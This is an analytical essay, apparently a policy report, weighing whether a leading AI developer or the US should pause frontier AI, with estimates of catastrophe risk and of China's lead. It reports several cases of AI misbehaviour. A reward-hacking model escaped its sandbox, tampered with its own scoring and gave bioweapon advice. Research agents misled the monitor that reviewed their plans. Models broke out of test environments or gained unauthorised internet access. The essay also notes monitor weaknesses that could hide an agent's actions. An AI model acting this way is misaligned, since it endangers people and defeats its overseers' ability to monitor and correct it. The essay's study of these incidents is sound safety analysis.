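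The estimates also have different deadlines. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance at more than 10% over the same period. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so the same researcher might give a higher answer to it.

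Small changes in wording can change survey answers a lot. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Since such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, the answers about extinction may not be very stable either. Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the extinction question was about 50%, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

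No survey question exactly matches p, the formula's term for the risk if the present leader builds advanced AI without a pause. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimists may be counting on governments to ban or restrict AI. If so, their answers understate p. But the survey question also covers catastrophes people deliberately cause with AI, such as an engineered pandemic, which don't belong in p. It isn't clear which error is larger.

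### How much depends on r

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Presumably most of them expect this to help, but that doesn't tell us how much. The amount matters a great deal. These are the baseline break-even probabilities for several values of r:

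| Share of risk removed (r) | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None: the pause harms anyway | 0% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 17% | 44% |

When p is 20%, doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 roughly doubles how much risk of losing the lead is worth accepting for a pause. With the same p and an r of 0.05, the pause removes one percentage point of risk and compute overhang adds one back, so the pause isn't worth any risk to the lead. Someone who puts p at 50% and r at 0.05 has less reason to pause than someone who puts p at 20% and r at 0.25.

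### What existing models can teach

Belrose argues that safety research stalls without new models to study. Some of the best evidence against this comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models learn partly by practising in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Some environments have faults that let a model earn a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with such faults.

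In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The researchers had reproduced a serious kind of misalignment and identified one of its causes using models and environments they already had, so they could do the same work during a pause.

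But researchers can only study the problems that existing models have. Some failures may be too rare or too minor to notice today but become dangerous in a more capable successor. This limits r. Suppose 40% of the risk comes from failures researchers can already study, and a pause lets them eliminate half of that risk. Then r is 0.2, and even eliminating all of it would only raise r to 0.4.

### AI that does the safety research

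AI could make each month of a pause more productive by doing some of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. It could see what the other agents had tried and build on their results. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were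 not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden to check whether improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen.

It did carry over for all ten problems, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six human researchers. The best human proposal did far better than the human average, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20%.

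In the study, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, as the agents could. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as fair, but they note that an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on these ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Many plans for aligning superintelligence need a weaker AI to align a stronger one in this way, though the difference in capability here was small. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further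 training on other tasks.

These results have opposing effects on the value of a pause. If AI can do years of safety research in a few months, a short pause can have a large r. But research that takes two days doesn't need a pause, since companies could do it while they develop new models. A pause adds most where research is slow even with AI's help. Chen and colleagues expect some research to stay slow, because certain failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and experiments on those failures would take much longer than half an hour.

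### Errors that nobody notices

Checking alignment research may be harder than producing it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, thinks a lab should already stop on its own.

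Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned. Giving it the chance to cause a disaster and watching what it does would be too dangerous. Researchers must therefore judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and combine many results that may share the same mistake. Ten studies that rest on one false assumption are little better than one study, but can look like overwhelming evidence.

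People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AIs doing alignment research to be harder to find. Training rewards AIs for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. In most sciences later experiments would expose an error, but in alignment research the first clear sign might be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

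The benchmark study avoids most of these difficulties because a score shows whether a method works. Even so, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly, agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The monitor found these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which future models may not do.

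If Bowkis and colleagues are right, r could even be negative, because a company that would have held back a suspicious model might release it after a year of reassuring but mistaken research. Human experts could use a pause to check the AI's work, which they don't have time to do in a race. That would be a better use of it than generating more results.

### Computing power and timing

In Gan's model, a pause that gave safety research 11 times as much computing power would make it just over twice as fast. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety, so moving all of that half to safety would raise the safety share to 55%. He also assumes that half of the usual progress in safety needs no computing power of its own, and that the rest grows only with the square root of the computing power used for safety.

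The company might not move any of its computing power to safety research. Under the temporary halt that the AI Futures Project proposes, all computing power would go to serving customers, leaving none for safety experiments. In Gan's formula, safety research then runs at half its normal speed. A year of that halt would produce less safety progress than three months of a halt that moved the computing power to safety, so pauses of the same length can have very different values of r.

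There is a similar disagreement about timing. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whether the available AI is weak or strong. He also places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid progress, so the research has to come before then. The AI Futures Project and Bostrom expect more capable AI to speed up the research, and the benchmark study gives some support to this view. But more capable AI is also harder to check, and if already misaligned, it could sabotage the research meant to correct it.

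### What the laboratories' own pauses achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026:

| Company and length | What stopped | How the company used the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about a month from April | Changes to the environments for training its main models | Rebuilt its checks, flagged over 10% of the environments and fixed them before using them again |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Training in higher-risk environments | Built a detector for attempts to escape or to reach the internet |
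| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | One kind of training for models it planned to release | Isolated its systems better and monitored more of them |
| OpenAI, September to October 1 | Training of its most capable models | Had AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found |

Anthropic's April freeze is good evidence that a pause can uncover problems. The company had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it found that some training had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The experiment with 80 faulty environments suggests that fixing such problems matters. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the faults left after the freeze contributed to the break-ins it reported in July. A second month might also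 achieve less than the first, once the backlog of unchecked environments is gone.

OpenAI used its summer pause mainly for security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that new monitors look for signs of unauthorised activity, and that staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Safety projects were among the first OpenAI moved to its more secure systems, which suggests that the summer pause had interrupted some of them too.

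OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. The two-week pause can't explain most of this improvement, because OpenAI credits several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and success on a test modelled on a known incident is weak evidence about other failures.

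In September, a few weeks after the summer pause, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. That led to the second pause, during which agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified this.

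These pauses made some accidents less likely, so their r was probably above zero. Neither company has estimated how much the pauses lowered the risk of catastrophe. Better containment helps mainly with models that people can still contain, and may do little against a superintelligence.

### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project gives one of the few explicit estimates from which r can be calculated. In its example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to progress from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at almost every intellectual task. The group supposes this pace would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Its proposed limit on risk would lower the chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

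That removes 35 of the 75 points, so r is about 0.47. With p at 75% and the other baseline values unchanged, the break-even probability rises from 50% to about 66%. If the same r applied when p was 20%, the break-even probability would be about 16%.

Both percentages are judgments that the group gives "for the sake of example", and it says that it is highly uncertain how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment is. It expects the limit to help partly by slowing companies down when the danger is greatest. But the limit would also reward companies for choosing safer designs, paying for better monitoring and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A plain pause would provide extra time without necessarily changing these practices, so its r could be lower.

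Gan chose the productivity of safety research in his model so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example. His result that a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would have been therefore follows from the group's judgment and isn't independent evidence for it.

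## How likely a pause is to hand over the lead

A pause may make more safety research possible, but the leader may lose its position while it waits. In the break-even formula, q is how much the pause raises the probability that another actor takes the lead for good. Nobody can measure q directly, but researchers have measured how far China is behind the United States, which gives a starting point for estimating how long the United States could safely pause alone.

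### How far behind China is

Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day since 2023, it estimates how long ago the best American model was only as good as that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. When the data end in December 2025, the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

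On this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then shrinks suddenly, so estimates depend on their date. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) relays a report that the gap fell to a few weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot AI and Alibaba had just released Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap could reach nine months. By then, American companies had released stronger models and made distillation harder, and the US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months.

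The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But they have also been eight points behind on the index, which would normally take seven months to gain, since Epoch AI calculates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Both figures can be right because models improve in jumps. If the frontier has just risen by eight points in four months, a rival is four months behind but may need longer than that to gain those eight points.

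On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on models' answers, the American lead over China had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited by War on the Rocks. This percentage doesn't show how many months China is behind, and voters may not notice differences that would matter in difficult research.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models, because Chinese companies tend to release theirs sooner. That would raise Epoch's seven months to about nine. But the lead also varies by skill. In ChinaTalk's view, it is smallest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. AI research is mostly software work, so the lead that matters most for a pause may be shorter than the average.

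### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The more China depends on American progress, the longer the United States could pause before China caught up.

ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate of this dependence. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese competitors, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

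Distillation lets a follower skip training that takes a lot of computing power. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can instead train on the finished model's answers. In an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, training on 800,000 examples from its strongest model raised a small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments, but such evidence is scarce, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one.

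The estimate also depends on the ratio of computing power. IFP's ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, a ratio of about five. By the same rule, that would give a lead of about eight months, which leaves very little for distillation to explain. But IFP's ratio is more relevant here because it compares the companies that build the best models, while the Federal Reserve's figures are for whole countries.

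Some experts think distillation matters less. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly give a model a good starting point, and that the big gains come from the model's own reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write training data, but distillation is much cheaper. If he is right, losing access to American models would cost these companies money without slowing them much. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) says that distillation can improve models only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.

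ChinaTalk agrees that distillation is only part of the explanation, and adds other ways followers benefit from the leader. They can learn which methods work before spending money on them, and can buy the same training data and practice tasks a few months later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind if all of these benefits were removed. They would also disappear if American companies stopped making progress, even if nobody did anything about distillation.

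Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that replicating a rival's methods or training on its models' outputs mainly helps a company catch up. To overtake the rival, the company has to improve its algorithms and data faster than the rival does. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could do this with so much less computing power, since American companies can run more experiments and also borrow Chinese ideas.

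American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new defences have cut the amount of data collected by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the steps it takes on a customer's computer, so coding skills are especially hard to protect.

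### Limits on computing power and delayed releases

American companies could slow down by using less computing power for research or by waiting longer to release finished models. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would probably keep its lead in either case, though the two approaches affect it differently.

A limit on computing power slows the American companies. But each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share slows progress less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose one of their four doublings and still have eight times as much as their rivals. Their 13-month advantage would shrink to just under ten months. If distillation still let rivals recover 6.5 months, the lead would fall to a little over three months. If it still let them recover half the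 advantage, the lead would be about five months. This reasoning doesn't apply to a halt, because a company that stops all capability work makes no progress however many chips it owns.

When an American company delays a release, its internal research continues at full speed, but its followers have less to copy. Suppose distillation and similar methods are worth six months of progress to China. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the true lead might stay the same or grow. Epoch's measure could still show the gap closing, because it counts American progress only once the public can see it. A government that relied on that measure might end the delays because it wrongly believed China was catching up.

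### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leader had the capability its rival has now. But as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, forecasting how long the rival will need to reach today's frontier depends on assumptions about its computing power, its staff and how much AI speeds up its research.

Gan has a formula for making this forecast. He assumes that the rival advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month. Diffusion also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, which he calls δ (delta). If the gap is G, the rival therefore advances by a + δG a month. Once the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink, and the rival gains less and less from diffusion because there is less left to copy. The time until the gap reaches zero is:

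T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to the rival's own research when the leader stops.

Suppose the leader gains one unit of capability a month and is six units ahead, which is a six-month lead. The rival also gains one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. So δ is 0.8 / 6, or about 0.133, and u is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The catch-up time is ln(5) / 0.133, or about 12 months. After the first six months, the rival has closed about two-thirds of the gap, but its speed has fallen to less than half a unit a month, so the last third takes another six months.

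If diffusion provides a smaller share of the rival's progress, a halt slows the rival less. For three possible leads, the formula gives these catch-up times:

| Lead | No diffusion | 25% from diffusion | 50% from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4.6 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 8.1 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 10.4 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

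Nobody has measured what share of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that China is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up, and calculates the share that would make both true. It is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Because the calculation assumes the 12 months, it can't confirm that estimate. Beren and Chan both give reasons to think China depends on diffusion less than these percentages imply.

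In a fuller version of the model, computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. A rival that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion again catches up in 12 months. At 41% it needs 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it needs 6.0 months. If the rival also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months, less than the original lead, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when making the same progress.

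In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion from the start of the pause raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, because a rival that loses access to American models doesn't immediately get better at its own research. This weighs against the United States letting China go on copying so that it stays dependent. The danger of cutting China off is that over several years it would learn to do without American models, and would then have less to lose when American progress stopped. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese researchers already doubt the wisdom of relying on distillation, and American companies may come to regret cutting them off.

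The formula also applies to pacing. If the leader in the six-month example slows to half a unit a month, the gap shrinks to about 2.25 units, at which point the rival has slowed to the same speed. The rival never overtakes, but the leader could then halt completely for only about seven months before the rival caught up, instead of 12. If the leader slows to less than 0.2 units a month, the speed of the rival's own research, the rival eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first.

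### Losing the lead for a while or for good

A rival that moves ahead during a pause may not stay ahead. In Gan's model, a leader that halts for 36 months falls behind a rival that keeps working, but is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it resumes. The leader accumulates computing power throughout the pause, while the rival has nobody to copy once it moves in front. At the same level of capability, the rival's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed.

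That 13% comes from the same assumptions as the 12-month catch-up time. If Chinese companies are better at their own research than Gan assumes, they would catch up sooner and be harder to overtake again. But his model doesn't include the possibility of the former leader copying its rival, and American companies could do that easily if China kept publishing open-weight models.

The rival could also make a temporary lead permanent, for example by using it to sabotage American data centres or gain a military advantage. Gan accepts that a temporary lead may be valuable in itself, and his analysis of agreements between countries relies on that assumption.

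China's shortage of chips may not last through a pause of several years. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Chinese manufacturers aim to produce five times as many advanced chip wafers within one to two years. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment still limit how many usable chips these manufacturers get from each wafer. But Chan thinks the restrictions have also pushed China to build its own industry, so they may slow Chinese AI now but strengthen it later. The American advantage of 16 to one is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at the end of a long pause.

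### From months to a probability

Estimates of catch-up time have to become a probability before they can go into the break-even formula. Suppose that any catch-up time from 6 to 18 months is equally likely. This range covers most of the estimates above, but it is only an example. The chance that China catches up during a nine-month pause is then:

(9 − 6) / (18 − 6) = 25%

For a six-month pause the chance is zero, and for a 12-month pause it is 50%.

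The 25% is an upper limit on q because the United States might later regain the lead. If four in ten such losses were permanent, q would be 10%. With the other values at baseline, a nine-month pause does harm if more than about a third of these losses are permanent when p is 20%, or more than four-fifths when p is 40%. People who agree about how fast China would catch up can therefore still disagree about the pause because they differ on whether the United States could regain the lead.

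This upper limit assumes that a leader still ahead when the pause ends stays ahead. But a leader that resumes with only one month's advantage might later lose it through a single theft or a lucky discovery by a rival, so q must include that possibility too.

### Rivals in the same country

A single company could pause for far less time than the United States as a whole before losing its lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on Epoch's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis's index, as Tom's Hardware reports. The indexes use different tests, so the companies may not have changed places. But neither seems to be many months ahead, so whichever is ahead would probably lose its lead if it paused alone for half a year.

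The American lead over China would hardly change, though, because other American companies would carry on. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that pauses alone therefore has a high q, but the new leader would probably be another American company, so many people would put v close to 1. Chinese companies become the nearest rivals only if all the leading American companies stop together.

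### Whether China would choose to slow down

China might also choose to slow down, which would make an American pause a mutual one. The first reactions to Amodei's call of September 12 were hostile. Exame (2026) collected several from Chinese AI researchers and engineers:

- Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had written the day before Amodei's call that those who already have resources can afford a pause, while those still building their careers can't. He thought a general pause would close the frontier to newcomers.
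- Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on Qwen, complained that Americans were telling others to slow down just as they tried to speed up.
- Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why Americans always get to define the game and then change its rules.

The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of proposing a quiet cold war over AI to extend the American lead. His essay made the accusation easier by combining its call for restraint with measures to hold China back. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were planning to go faster. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it had raised $5 billion and would spend 60% of it on its next model and on a system that can train itself.

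These are the reactions of people who compete with American companies, and the Chinese government may see things differently. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for AGI and mainly wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices. A government with that aim would give up less by halting frontier research, and would have less reason to rush ahead if the United States stopped. But in September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main arena of rivalry between the superpowers. He also called for global rules on AI safety.

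Relations were already tense before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model and obtaining banned Nvidia chips. Beijing replied that American companies had copied Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation. It also said it was ready to cooperate with Washington on AI, and the two governments now have a dialogue that covers managing AI risks.

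A dialogue falls far short of an agreement to pause. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to check that both sides comply. Because China might not cooperate, IFP also wants US intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power abroad.

The chance that China joins the pause lowers q, but only in proportion to that chance. A one in five chance that China would observe a nine-month pause would lower the upper limit on q in the earlier example from 25% to 20%. With p at 20%, the pause would then do harm if more than about two-fifths of the losses were permanent, up from a third.

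## How much worse a different leader would be

A rival that overtakes the United States during a pause might be less careful, which would make a misalignment catastrophe more likely and raise p′. Or it might build AI that works as intended and use it to entrench bad rule, which would lower v.

### Careless rivals and oppressive rivals

Arguments about losing to China often fail to separate these two worries. When Bessent contrasts the good guys with the bad guys, he doesn't say whether the bad guys would lose control of AI or use it against everyone else. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that widespread use of Chinese AI would embed both Communist Party ideology and security vulnerabilities in foreign systems. Chinese developers could fix the vulnerabilities by taking more care, but that wouldn't remove the ideology.

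People often argue about the lead without discussing either worry. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes people in Washington who want a bigger lead over China before the United States slows down. When she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China drives this demand more than any measured gap does. A sensible answer would depend on what China would do if it took the lead.

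A single trait can also raise one of the two estimates and lower the other. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Beijing is obsessed with control and so has little reason to let AI act unchecked. A government like that might be less likely to lose control of its AI but more likely to use it for repression.

### Safety practice in the two countries

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. These are some of the grades for the American and Chinese companies:

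| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F |

The existential safety grade is the most relevant to p′, because it covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring and its alignment research. The top three American companies do better than the Chinese ones, though none does well. But Meta and xAI fail, as the Chinese companies do, and xAI's overall score is below those of Z.ai and Alibaba. If the top three paused and xAI took the lead, p′ might be as high as it would be if a Chinese company led.

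The grades rely mostly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell whether a company does little safety work or just publishes little about it. This matters especially for the Chinese companies, since neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered its survey.

Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests that they kept private.

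Since then, several of them have done more. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and that DeepSeek hired a third party to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages. This improvement is only a few months old and may not last, but it makes the 3.6% figure a poor guide to what these companies would do if they were ahead.

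Containment has failed on both sides. The American failures include the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the closed environment in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Other people can also modify China's open-weight models and pass them on with little oversight, and a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can't recall the copies. But openness has some safety benefits. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the attack because more restricted American models were less useful.

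Companies' promises are a weak guide to their behavior in either country. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that companies elsewhere had complied unevenly.

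### What the two governments require

China's government takes loss of control seriously on paper. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and calls for vigilance about whether progress will outrun human foresight and control. But SemiAnalysis says the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version wasn't binding either, though it could preview future standards.

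Some stricter rules are coming. The Standard reports that a policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The government also plans a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

It's less clear how much of this effort is aimed at misalignment. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, finds that regulators still focus mostly on whether AI-generated content follows state rules, and that leading companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. Enforcement may also be unreliable. *Local detours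 on a narrow path* cites a 2025 study that calls it "selective and uneven".

American AI rules are not strict. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed reporting laws. The federal centre that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility among many agencies and has no specialised testing centre like these. If it decided to impose caution, it could probably do so faster than Washington could.

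This evidence gives some reason to set p′ above p when the present leader is one of the top three American companies, but it doesn't justify any particular number, including the ten-point difference in the baseline case. It also covers Chinese companies only while they are some months behind. A company that moved ahead might test its models more carefully because nobody else had built anything like them, or it might rush to stay in front.

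American policy could also affect p′. Several people told the Asia Society that US restrictions on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for safety testing. Chinese companies want those restrictions lifted, so they have a motive to say this. But if the claim is true, the restrictions make the United States less likely to lose its lead and also make losing it more dangerous.

### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

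Even a perfectly careful rival could leave the world much worse off. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, economist Bryan Caplan explained that totalitarian regimes have tended not to last because leaders die, their successors may not believe in the system, and people can see that freer countries are richer. He feared that a totalitarian world government would remove that comparison, and that new technology could help rulers deal with succession.

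AI could also end a dictator's dependence on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides. AI systems doing those jobs might never refuse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that if an institution became dominant, advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of that institution's goals and go on pursuing them for millions of years. Their claim applies to good goals as well as bad ones.

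The Communist Party already uses AI to control information. When the campaign group Human Rights in China asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened on June 4, 1989, the model avoided answering, according to the group's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). Chinese technical standards treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) therefore warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is good evidence of how the Party would use AI at home, but much weaker evidence that it would impose the same system on the rest of the world.

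### Whether being first gives lasting control

China could impose its system on everyone only if leading in AI gave it power over other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They point out that losing the race would be much less frightening if the lead didn't bring that power, because other countries could resist together and might catch up in time.

A country could even keep its lead permanently without ruling anyone else. The United States has led the world in software for decades, and China still governs itself. If AI is similar, v could be close to 1 for most people outside China. The United States would also gain less from leading, since its lead wouldn't let it spread democracy by force.

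### Concentrated power at home

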